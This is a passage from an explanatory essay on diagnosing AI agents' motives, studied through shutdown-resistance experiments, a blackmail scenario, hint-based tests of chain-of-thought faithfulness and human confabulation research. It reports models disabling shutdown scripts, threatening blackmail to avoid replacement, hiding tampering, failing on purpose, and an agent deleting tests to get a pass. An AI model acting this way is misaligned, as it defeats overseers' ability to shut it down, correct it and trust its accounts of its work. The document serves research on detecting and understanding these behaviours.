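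AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* acknowledges that this split depends on which features the researchers chose. It also says the study gives less evidence about why a feature has its effect. For example, a goal conflict might lead a model to pursue its own goal against people, or it might just make the opportunity to misbehave more noticeable.

### The dispute over shutdown

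In July 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, published experiments that seemed to show models trying to stay switched on. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave each model a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, the model received a notice that the computer it was running on would shut down. In 79 of 100 runs, o3 changed or disabled the shutdown script so that it could carry on. The researchers then told the models to allow themselves to be shut down. Three OpenAI models still sabotaged the script in some runs, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied every time.

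Some commenters objected that the models had two conflicting instructions, since a model that is shut down can't finish its problems. Palisade responded with four clearer prompts. Sabotage became less common, but OpenAI's models still often disabled the script. One of them, codex-mini, prevented shutdown in 47 per cent of runs, although the prompt told it to allow shutdown "even if you have not completed the task".

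Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade tested self-preservation, one of several hypotheses for why models resist shutdown, by warning the models that they would "never run again" after a shutdown. Every model they tried resisted substantially more often. This would be expected if the models wanted to survive, but the researchers thought the warning was unrealistic and that the models had probably recognised it as fiction.

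Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda then rebuilt the experiment for Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* They used a stricter measure than Palisade, under which a model complied only if its very next step was the command that would trigger the shutdown. A model that looked around the files first and then gave in counted as resisting. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version:

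| What the model was told | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| It may get a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Complying comes before every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after a wipe | 100% |
| Shut down, but only after finishing the problems | 100% |

When Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, it wrote in its chain of thought that it had to find a way to finish the problems or save its progress. The clearest instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, neither of which tried to avoid shutdown in any of its 500 runs. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive, though they did not rule out a mild preference for staying on.

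The rise from 84 to 100 per cent may be partly due to another change in the prompt, which also told Gemini to keep issuing the command. Gemini had sometimes tried to accept the shutdown by doing nothing, so some of the earlier "resistance" was a mistake about how to comply. But in other runs it had tried to rename the shutdown script or remove the script's permission to run.

A larger difficulty is that a clear order to accept shutdown doesn't separate the two explanations very well. A confused model would obey it, but so would a model that prefers to keep running and gives more weight to instructions. One commenter on the DeepMind post argued for an explanation of the second kind, in which the model sees that staying on would help with its task but puts the explicit order first. A reply defending the results distinguished avoiding shutdown to finish one particular job from a general tendency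 to stay on. The experiment gives good evidence of avoiding shutdown to finish a job, and hardly any of a general tendency. The commenter did not accept this distinction, since many other jobs would also give a model a reason to stay on.

The threat to wipe the model is a better test, because a model that wants to survive then has a stronger reason to resist, while a confused model should behave the same with or without the threat. Google DeepMind found no effect, but Palisade had found a large one with its own version. Google DeepMind added the threat to instructions so clear that the model already complied in every run. This could have hidden a weak preference for survival, though not a strong one.

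A reader of Palisade's post ran Palisade's code with a new prompt, which described the job as a scored exercise in which a model facing shutdown would earn points for allowing it. In 100 runs each, o3 and o4-mini never avoided shutdown, and codex-mini did so once. With a version of the "never run again" warning added, no model avoided shutdown more than twice in 100 runs. The reader had adjusted the prompt on o4-mini and codex-mini until it worked, so the analysis is circular for those two models, this time biased toward allowing shutdown. The prompt was not adjusted on o3, so its result doesn't have this problem.

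These results fit much better with a strong tendency to finish the task than with a strong wish to survive. The two sides disagree less than the argument suggests. One of Palisade's researchers later agreed that the behaviour comes largely from something like a drive to complete tasks. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, but points out that most of Palisade's results with twelve other models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. Still, models did disable the shutdown scripts, and an agent that does this to finish its maths exercises is a problem for whoever needs to switch it off.

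### Resampling a decision to blackmail

Besides changing the prompts a model reads, researchers can use resampling to test what it writes. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues did this with a better-known case of apparent self-preservation. In a scenario that Anthropic published in 2025, a model manages email for a fictional company. It learns from the messages that an executive plans to wipe and replace it that afternoon, and that he is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose the affair. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing such behaviour in its original blackmail tests.

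Chains of thought that lead to blackmail often contain sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether those sentences affect what the model does. They collected 20 chains of thought ending in blackmail from each of four reasoning models. They removed each sentence in turn, let the model continue 100 times from that point, and sorted the outcomes into six categories, from explicit blackmail to acceptance.

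If the outcomes change when a sentence is gone, the sentence had some influence. The measure of that change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(outcome) × log [p(outcome) / q(outcome)]

Here q gives the probabilities of the outcomes with the sentence in place, and p gives them without it. If the two are identical, the divergence is zero. For example, if there are only two outcomes and the model blackmails half the time without the sentence, a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003 (using natural logarithms) corresponds to a rise from 50 per cent to about 52 or 54 per cent. A rise to 80 per cent gives a divergence of about 0.19.

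If one sentence is removed, the model may write the same thing again two lines later, in which case the comparison would show almost no effect even if the idea was essential. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled each time the idea came back and counted the removals needed before it stayed away, a count they call the sentence's resilience. Their second measure, "counterfactual++ importance", is the KL divergence calculated only from runs in which nothing similar to the sentence appears again.

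Sentences about self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four removals, and their importance was negligible, at about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing the executive to say that his affair would come out, mattered more. The simpler measure had given all kinds of sentence much the same importance. Macar and colleagues suggest that the talk of survival is closer to a rationalisation than a cause, and that the decision comes from noticing the leverage and forming a plan. They also found that resampled sentences changed the outcome more than handwritten ones, which matters for experiments that insert reasoning into a chain of thought.

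They call the self-preservation result a null finding and do not claim it settles whether the models were protecting themselves. A model could respond to the threat without writing about it. The experiment shows what happens when the model stops writing about its survival. It doesn't show what happens without the threat, because the emails announcing the wipe stayed in the prompt throughout.

Those two changes can have very different effects. When Singh and colleagues repeatedly removed R1's sentences about the earlier copy of itself, the model hid the tampering in 33.0 per cent of runs instead of 46.9 per cent. When they changed who had written the note, the rate fell to 7.4 per cent. R1's written reasoning accounted for only part of its response to the note.

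The blackmail prompt also told the model to consider what its situation implied for its "ability to continue pursuing your goals". *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* reports that when Hopman and colleagues removed that instruction, blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86 to 18 per cent. This is a far larger effect than Macar and colleagues found for any talk of survival, although the two studies tested different models.

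### Where these experiments can mislead

An edit may not change what the investigator meant it to change. In the arithmetic test, Singh and colleagues first tried adding a sentence saying they wanted an accurate picture of the model's maximum ability. R1 still failed on purpose in 34.9 per cent of runs, because it noticed the sentence but found reasons to disregard it. Anyone who looked only at that rate might have concluded that confusion explained less than half of the behaviour.

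An edit can also change more than the reason being tested. When the researchers presented the number game as a casual pastime instead of a serious assessment, Kimi's cheating fell from 76.8 to 56.5 per cent. But Kimi also became more likely to treat the game as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating and hid part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* recommends scenarios that could plausibly occur in real use, partly because a model may respond to an artificial one by playing along.

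A model may also suspect that it is being tested. In Google DeepMind's shutdown experiment, Gemini raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33 per cent of the runs where it didn't comply, and in 89 per cent of those where it had been told to comply. Such suspicion doesn't always change what a model does. Singh and colleagues found that, in one of their scenarios, a model behaved nearly the same whether or not it mentioned a possible test.

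In that scene, Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors for money, and read in the company's files that the company's main client was using the product to track an ethnic minority in Myanmar. It raised concerns in the email in 65 per cent of runs. Taking out the ethically troubling material lowered this to 35 per cent, and only removing several possible reasons together brought it close to zero. Changing the company's country from Myanmar to Sweden, with nothing else changed, lowered the rate only from 65 to 59 per cent. Once the researchers had removed most of the other reasons, the same change cut the rate from 19 to 3 per cent. If several reasons are each enough for an action, removing any one of them may change nothing, and an investigator who tests them one at a time could wrongly dismiss them all.

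Because the true reason can't be looked up, *Model Incrimination* relies on whether independent experiments lead to the same conclusion. That helps with a model's general tendencies, but a programmer usually wants to know why the agent made one particular deletion. Suppose the coding agent deletes the test in 60 per cent of runs when a comment calls it obsolete, and in 45 per cent when there is no comment. If the comment never prevents a deletion, it made the difference in only a quarter of the deletions in runs with the comment (15 out of every 60). The other three quarters would have happened anyway, and the rates don't show which group a particular deletion belongs to.

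Resampling from just before the deletion helps narrow down the reasons for it, because it preserves what the agent had done up to that point. Investigators did this with transcripts from real incidents in 2026. The method requires a saved transcript and a copy of the files as they were. Even with both, conditions may differ from the original run if the agent used an outside service that now returns different results.

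## Whether a chain of thought states what drove the answer

If the coding agent wrote "this test covers the old refund rules, so I can remove it" before deleting the test, the programmer needs to know whether writing that line influenced what the agent did, and whether the line leaves out anything that influenced the agent.

A text can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Suppose the instruction also mentioned that the release was an hour away, and the deadline led the agent to look for a reason to delete the test. It wrote the line about the refund rules and deleted the test because of that line. The line affected what the agent did, but it leaves out the deadline. Now suppose instead that the chain of thought is complete because it mentions both the deadline and the refund rules, and both moved the agent. The text still had no effect if the agent would have deleted the test without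 writing anything.

Researchers test whether a chain of thought affects the answer by changing the text and seeing whether the answer changes. They can also test whether it is complete, by changing something else that affects the answer and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it.

### The hint test

Most of the evidence about completeness comes from a simple experiment with multiple-choice questions. A researcher asks a model a question, then asks it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model answered D before and answers B now, the hint probably changed its answer. The researcher then checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. The score is

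score = (switches to the hinted answer where the reasoning mentions the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

Questions on which the model kept its answer don't count, because there is no sign that the hint affected them.

Some switches happen by chance, since a model's answers vary from run to run. To estimate how many, researchers look at switches to options that the hint did not favour. If a question has n options, n − 2 of them are neither the model's original answer nor the hinted one. Let p be the proportion of questions on which the model switches to the hinted option, and q the proportion on which it switches to one of those n − 2. If chance switches fall evenly on the options, the model should switch to the hinted option by chance on a proportion q / (n − 2) of the questions. The hint then accounts for only this fraction of the switches to the hinted option:

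α = 1 − q / ((n − 2) × p)

Dividing the score by α gives the corrected score, with a maximum of 1.

For example, suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each, and the hint always points to an option it did not choose. When shown the hint, it switches to the hinted option on 240 questions and to one of the other two options on 80. Its reasoning mentions the hint in 60 of the 240, so its score is 25 per cent. The 80 other switches, an average of 40 per option, suggest that about 40 of the 240 were also due to chance, so α is 0.83 and the corrected score is 60 out of 200, or 30 per cent. This assumes that the model never mentioned the hint when it switched by chance.

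A model's faithfulness score can rise without the model becoming any better at acknowledging hints. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) describes a program that checks whether a model's explanation acknowledges the hint and, if it doesn't, removes the hint and runs the model again. The model then returns to the answer it gave without the hint, so the case no longer counts as a switch. If the checks are accurate and the model's answers don't vary, the score is exactly 1. This is still an improvement, because unacknowledged hints no longer affect the final answers.

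### Scores from 2023 to 2026

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), they added misleading features to prompts. Some prompts attributed an answer to an authority, and others contained worked examples in which the position of the answer followed a pattern. These features changed the models' answers to a range of reasoning problems, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

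*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to reasoning models with six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata and a leaked piece of grading code. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. According to Young, models rewarded in training for exploiting such hints used them more but mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

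Young found much higher rates in his own tests. He tested 12 models with published weights on 498 questions, using similar hints, and the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. They mentioned the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases, ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used for each word explained little of this spread. The models were much more likely to mention a hint that came from unauthorised access to the answers (79.4 per cent) than a claim that they had given the same answer before (35.5 per cent). Young did not correct for chance switches. His hints were also more explicit than Chen and colleagues', which may have made models mention them more.

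Anthropic had written, in the reports it publishes with its models, that its recent models rarely used hints and that the test therefore no longer worked on them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes this in *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*. People designed the experiments and an automated system ran them. All thirty models in the study, including Claude Fable 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6, followed some incorrect hints. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, followed a black square placed beside the wrong option on 24 per cent of the questions where it could have done so.

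The GPT-5.6 models followed incorrect hints at some of the highest rates in the study but rarely mentioned them. That looks worse than the 2025 results, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show outsiders only a summary of their newest models' reasoning. The summary could omit a hint that the full text mentions, so outsiders can't tell from this result how complete the full text was.

Redwood Research also found that all thirty models mentioned incorrect hints more often than correct ones. Part of the difference comes from chance. Researchers can use a correct hint only on a question the model got wrong, and the model sometimes gets such a question right when asked again without a hint. Sonnet 4.5 did so about 15 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 about 31 per cent. Chance switches therefore land on the hinted answer more often than on the other answers, and the usual correction doesn't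 account for this. After dropping every question that a model ever got right without a hint, Redwood still found a median gap of 19 percentage points, down from 34.

A fairly innocent explanation for what remains is that, when the hint is right, the model can find a sound argument for the answer and has no need to cite the hint. An investigator should still worry about the omission, because an agent is most likely to leave out an influence when it has a respectable argument for the same action.

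### Deciding what counts as a mention

R1 scored 39 per cent in Chen and colleagues' study and 74.8 per cent in Young's. One reason may be that another language model usually does the marking, and different models give different scores. When Redwood Research had Claude 3 Opus mark R1's reasoning, the score was close to Chen and colleagues' figure. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same transcripts a much higher score. Redwood also found that R1 followed incorrect hints far less often than Chen and colleagues had reported, but could not explain the difference.

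One disputed transcript shows how hard the marking can be. R1 had to choose what a hospital should do about a mentally competent patient who refused insulin. The prompt contained grading code that gave the wrong answer, a court-appointed guardian. In its reasoning, R1 repeatedly concluded that the hospital should respect her refusal, but kept returning to the code. At one point it wrote "I'll go with that, but I need to reason", and later it settled on respecting her refusal again. In its final response, R1 then argued for the guardian at length without mentioning the code. Opus 4.8 marked this as faithful because the reasoning mentions the code and R1 seems to have switched because of it. Claude 3 Opus marked it as unfaithful because R1 argues in its reasoning against relying on the code.

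Young found similar disagreement in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) and argues that faithfulness scores are not an objective property of a model. For hints citing a professor in *Lie to Me*, a method that first searched for phrases such as "the professor said" counted 97.3 per cent of the chains as faithful. A method that asked a language model whether the reasoning depended on the hint counted 53.9 per cent. Comparing two models scored by the same method is therefore more informative than either model's score alone.

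What a reader learns also depends on whether they read the chain of thought or only the final answer. By a rough count of keywords, the models in Young's study mentioned the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

All of these scores measure omissions. A chain of thought can also cite something that had no effect, and the talk of survival in the blackmail experiments may be an example. The hint test can't detect this, so an investigator couldn't use it to determine whether Claude Mythos 5, in one of the 2026 incidents, acted on its stated belief that it was in a simulation.

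### Inserting a reason into the text

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, put a reason into a model's chain of thought and tested whether it changed the answer. They then asked the model to explain the answer.

The researchers asked three models for 50 different lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein among the scientists. The researchers then inserted a thought that the model should leave this item out, in either an extreme or a plausible version. For Einstein, the reason in the extreme version was hatred of humans, and in the plausible version it was that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. They ran each list 100 times on each model with the extreme thought, 100 times with the plausible one, and 100 times with neither,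 for a total of 45,000 answers. After each run with an inserted thought, they asked the model why it had not mentioned the item.

| Model | Inserted reason | Answers that still included the item | Replies that acknowledged the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Extreme | 26.4% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Plausible | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | Extreme | 8.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | Plausible | 7.1% | 70.9% |
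| Qwen3-8B | Extreme | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Plausible | 13.9% | 14.2% |

Without an insertion, all three models included the item more than 99 per cent of the time, so the inserted text had a very large effect. This is good evidence that a chain of thought can control an answer, but weaker evidence that ordinary reasoning does, because the inserted text was explicit about what to leave out and a model's own reasoning seldom is.

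The models usually gave other explanations when asked, such as a preference for scientists who did most of their work in the 20th century. Explanations given after the answer raise problems of their own, but these show that a reason can be in the chain of thought and have a large effect, yet be missing from what the model tells the user.

R1's figures probably understate how often it acknowledged the inserted reason. Hao and colleagues report 30,000 replies, the same as the number of runs with an insertion, so they seem to have asked the question even when R1 had kept the item in its list. R1 left the item out in only 56.4 per cent of the runs with a plausible reason. If all its acknowledgements came from those runs, the rate among them would be 63 per cent instead of 35. The same adjustment raises the rate for extreme reasons only from 5 to 7 per cent. The criterion was also strict, because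 a reply counted only if it restated the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own.

### Hints that work without being named

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers have concluded too much from the hint test. A chain of thought is a short summary of a very large computation, so it has to leave things out. A hint might also shape the steps a model writes without appearing in any of them. In that case the text would be incomplete, but the model would still have used those steps to reach the answer.

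One study gave hints to three small models, and the hint test classed at least 80 per cent of the resulting chains of thought as unfaithful. The study then applied two other tests to those chains. One replaced the chain with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. The other adjusted the model's weights to make it "unlearn" a step of the reasoning, then checked whether its answer without a chain of thought changed. For some models, more than half of the chains that had failed the hint test passed one of these. With Llama-3.2-3B, for example, replacing the chain changed the answer in up to 60 per cent of cases.

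The different results are compatible because the dots and unlearning experiments test whether the reasoning affects the answer, while the hint experiment tests whether the reasoning omits something that affected it.

Zaman and Srivastava also measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the text. Let p(x, c) be the probability that a model gives the hinted answer after reading prompt x and chain of thought c, and let x_h and c_h be the prompt with the hint and the chain written in response to it. Then

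direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The direct effect is the change in the probability of the hinted answer when the hint is added to the prompt and the original reasoning is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the original prompt is kept and the reasoning is replaced with what the model wrote when it had the hint. Suppose the probability of the hinted answer is 0.10 with neither change, 0.30 with only the hint and 0.35 with only the new reasoning. The direct effect is then 0.20 and the indirect effect 0.25, so the new reasoning makes the model more likely to give the hinted answer even when the hint is not in the prompt.

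For hints citing a professor, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three question sets, even though the chains never mentioned the hint. It was often about as large as the direct effect. When the hint was an answer in the metadata, most of the effect was direct, which suggests that the model took the answer and wrote the reasoning around it. The professor result fits the view in *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* that unfaithful reasoning is often more than a justification added afterwards. The paper suggests that models write sentences that help them reach an answer, and that mentioning the hint may not help.

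Another of Zaman and Srivastava's findings is less convincing. They ran each question many times and counted it as a success if at least one chain of thought mentioned the hint. With 16 tries and a professor's opinion as the hint, one small model succeeded nearly 90 per cent of the time. They take this as a sign that single chains are merely incomplete. But a model that mentioned the hint in just 13 per cent of runs would have about the same success rate, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.89, and someone reading the transcript of one deletion has only one chain of thought to check. For the other two kinds of hint, extra tries made little difference to the small models.

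The language model that marked their chains of thought was also unreliable. Only 36 per cent of the mentions it flagged were real, and it found 31 per cent of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the dots and unlearning tests using only chains that contained none of the hint's words, and got the same overall result.

They are right that leaving out a hint doesn't show that the reasoning had no effect on the answer. But someone looking for the reason behind an action can still miss it. If a deadline leads the coding agent to write a persuasive argument that the test is obsolete, and the argument leads it to delete the test, a reader will see a real step in the process but not the deadline that prompted it.

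### Tasks too hard to do without writing

A chain of thought seems most likely to matter when a model could not have reached its answer without it. A model passes each piece of text through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of computation before producing the next word. For a longer calculation, it can write down an intermediate result and read it back, as a person does with long division on paper. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets out this argument. If a task is hard enough, the model has to write out steps that its answer depends on. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, therefore treats the chain of thought more as a scratchpad than as an account of the model's thinking.

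Emmons and colleagues tested this with hints that gave the answer outright and hints that required the model to compute it. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* reports that, with the simple hints, models gave the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint more often than they gave that answer with no hint. With the hints that required computation, the two rates were close. This suggests that it is much harder for a model to use complicated information without writing about it.

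Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that a small model, Gemma-2-9B, had solved correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. The model then reached a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time on school maths problems, 22.3 per cent on general knowledge questions and 40.9 per cent on a set of hard reasoning problems. It had originally solved 86.5, 74.8 and 57.9 per cent of the problems in these three sets, respectively.

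Because the altered steps differed in kind, Jia and Mu also compared the same kind of alteration across tasks. Altered numbers misled the model 64.5 per cent of the time on hard arithmetic, about 16 times as often as on school maths. Difficulty therefore seems to matter much more than the kind of error, at least for small models.

A correct answer after an altered step is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored its written reasoning, or it may have used it, noticing the error and correcting it without saying so. A language model used to classify these recoveries judged that between 4 and 89 per cent of them ignored the error, depending on its instructions. A small DeepSeek model trained to reason was less likely to follow errors in general, so a low rate of following errors in such a model may reflect careful checking.

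Even on hard tasks, a model may do the extra computation without writing it out. *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes models that solved complex reasoning tasks while writing only dots. A reader learns nothing from the dots, but each one gives the model another pass through its layers. According to *A transformer architecture alteration to incentivise externalised reasoning* (2026), developers can also train models to solve problems by internal computation alone. A task that one model has to work through in writing may be easy for another, so how much reasoning must be written out depends on the model as well as the task. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) adds that a model may use its written reasoning and still rely on processing it does not write down.

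A more basic limit of the argument from difficulty is that a reason can be simple even when the task is hard. The coding agent may need pages of working to find a bug, but it can decide to delete a test to get a pass without any. The argument therefore gives the programmer little assurance that such a decision would appear in the text. It gives more assurance about an elaborate plan, such as hiding one particular bug by disabling only the tests that would expose it, while keeping the results from looking suspicious, because the agent would have to work out which tests to disable.

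A chain of thought can help someone monitor an AI system even if it is not a full account of the system's reasons. METR concluded from its experiments that it might contain enough information for developers to do this in practice. However, in November, the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) reported a British test in which a reviewing model missed more violations when it also read the full reasoning.

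The programmer can still use the line about the refund rules as a hypothesis. They could resample from just before the line to test whether it mattered, and remove the deadline from the instruction to test whether the line left something out.

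## Explanations given after the decision

If the programmer asks the coding agent why it deleted the test, it will almost certainly give her a reason. That explanation comes too late to have influenced the deletion, so she can't check it by editing it and running the agent again, as she could with a line in the chain of thought. She has to compare it with other evidence about what the agent was responding to.

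### Lies, confabulations and honest mistakes

Suppose the agent deleted the test to get a pass, but tells the programmer that the test covered the old refund rules. The agent is lying if it represents its real reason and gives another one to mislead her, and confabulating if it produces the false explanation without aiming to mislead. The wording may be identical in both cases, so to show that the agent lied, an investigator needs evidence that it had access to its real reason when it answered.

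Now suppose the agent did delete the test because it thought the test was obsolete, and says so, but the test is current. Its explanation is faithful even though the belief it reports is mistaken, and the programmer can use the explanation to correct that belief.

The agent might also infer its reason from evidence. It could reread the transcript, see that just before deleting the test it had opened a file with a comment calling the test obsolete, and tell the programmer that the comment probably prompted the deletion. This is an honest inference, and it may well be correct. If it is wrong, an observer with the same transcript could have made the same kind of mistake. It becomes a confabulation when the agent states a wrong guess as if it knew. People do this too, and psychologists have studied how often.

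### People explaining their own choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. On this view, people explain a choice by relying on common ideas about what usually causes such choices, so their explanations are right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise.

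In their best-known experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had affected them, nearly everyone denied it.

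In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then named the first example they thought of in various categories. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the average rate of the expected answer doubled from 10 to 20 per cent. When the students explained their answers, they almost never mentioned the word pairs, and instead gave reasons such as Tide being the best-known detergent or the one their mother used. About half of those who gave the expected word would presumably have given it anyway, so some of these explanations may have been true.

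People also cite causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib, which made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the passage. But 86 per cent of those who had read the description said that it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted almost the same effect. Since both groups made the same mistake, those who had read the description were probably relying on the same general ideas about what makes a passage moving as those who were guessing.

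The experiments have weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and some people may have been right that another factor mattered more to them. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking experiment misunderstand what introspection is supposed to reveal. For example, a shopper could be right that one pair seemed the best to her without knowing that its position made it seem so.

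The stocking experiment also can't identify which individuals were wrong, because some people who chose the right-hand pair would have chosen that same pair in any position. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) noted in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that no experimental research programme had continued the original article's work, despite its fame. They had already found a way to detect individual confabulations.

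In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people were shown 15 pairs of photographs of women and chose the more attractive face in each. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. For three of these pairs, he used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead. People noticed only 46 of 354 switches (13 per cent) at the time, and no more than 26 per cent even counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed something.

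Most people explained a choice they hadn't made. Raters who didn't know which photographs had been switched found these explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as those of real choices. Some people cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman, so their explanations can't have been about the original choice. Other explanations still fitted the original face. For example, one man holding a picture of a solemn woman said he had chosen her because she smiled.

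Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, found the same effect with jam and tea. Shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas and chose one. The researchers then secretly switched the contents and asked the shoppers to try their choice again and explain it. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

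These experiments show that sincere, detailed and confident explanations can be false, but they don't measure how often ordinary explanations are false. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that confabulation is the norm, but people who explain real and switched choices in the same tone may still be right about their reasons for the real ones.

### What people can report

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, were more optimistic. They proposed that people can report information they paid attention to if it is still in short-term memory, but have to infer the answer when asked about something they never attended to. That would explain the failures in earlier experiments, because shoppers who never thought about position had no memory of its effect to report. Motives and reasons are particularly hard to report, and Ericsson and Simon say these may not be available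 at all.

How an investigator asks therefore matters. Ericsson and Simon give the example of someone who has just solved a problem. If the experimenter asks whether she broke it into smaller goals, a "yes" is weak evidence, because she could say that without remembering anything. If she immediately names particular goals, and they fit the problem and the other evidence about how she solved it, she probably remembers them. Asking about one attempt soon after it happened also works better than asking how she generally solves such problems.

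A programmer could question the coding agent in the same way. She could ask, "Which files did you read before you deleted the test, and what did you conclude about it from them?" and compare the details in the answer with the transcript. If she only asked, "Why did you delete it?", the agent might give a general justification that would suit many different deletions.

### Why a model is in a different position

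The human experiments are a good reason to test what models say about themselves, but they don't show how accurate models' explanations are. A model can usually reread the whole transcript, including commands and outputs that a person would have forgotten. This makes its account of what happened more reliable than a person's, although an observer could read the same transcript. But if the software has removed the chain of thought, the model may lack the best clue to its own reasons.

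Language models have also learned from many human explanations. A model trained on thousands of programmers' discussions of deleted tests can produce a plausible reason for deleting almost any test. It has learned the same kind of general ideas that Nisbett and Wilson thought people rely on to explain their own behavior, and it can use them whether or not they apply to what it did.

When the model explains the deletion, it is answering a new question and does not have to work through the original decision again. If the transcript and weights are unchanged, the activations from the earlier text should be the same as before, and the model can draw on them as it writes. But it may write a convincing answer from the text alone. If the programmer instead opens a new conversation and describes the deletion, the model doesn't have the earlier activations to use.

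Chance also complicates these explanations. Suppose the model gave the delete command a probability of 0.6 and a request for permission 0.4, and the software randomly picked the delete command. An explanation that lists only reasons for deleting makes the decision sound more settled than it was. The model can give considerations that made deletion more likely, but they don't explain why the random draw selected it.

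### Asking what would have changed the answer

Some explanations are precise enough to check directly. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that rates a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as at high risk of heart disease. A doctor asks what would have to be different for the model to predict low risk, and the answer is a blood pressure of 110. The doctor can test this by changing the blood pressure to 110 and asking the model again in a new conversation.

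The researchers tested seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on three yes-or-no questions: whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a house cost over $1.5 million, and whether a patient had heart disease. Each case had two to four features, such as age and education. The researchers asked each model about every combination of values, 1,600 to 1,936 per question, so they knew exactly where its answers changed. They then asked the model to alter each case in a way that would have reversed its answer.

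An alteration is valid if it really does change the model's answer. It is minimal if no smaller alteration would have done so. The researchers measured how far a valid alteration overshot with

excess distance = d(original, model's version) − d(original, nearest case with the opposite answer)

where d is the distance between two cases, on a scale on which the two most different cases are 1 apart.

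When the researchers asked for any alteration that would change the answer, the models nearly always gave a valid one, but it was usually much larger than necessary. All of o3's alterations were valid, with an average excess distance of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When asked to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, o3 often chose the largest value available for every feature: four floors, four bathrooms, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. An alteration that large does not show which smaller changes would have been enough.

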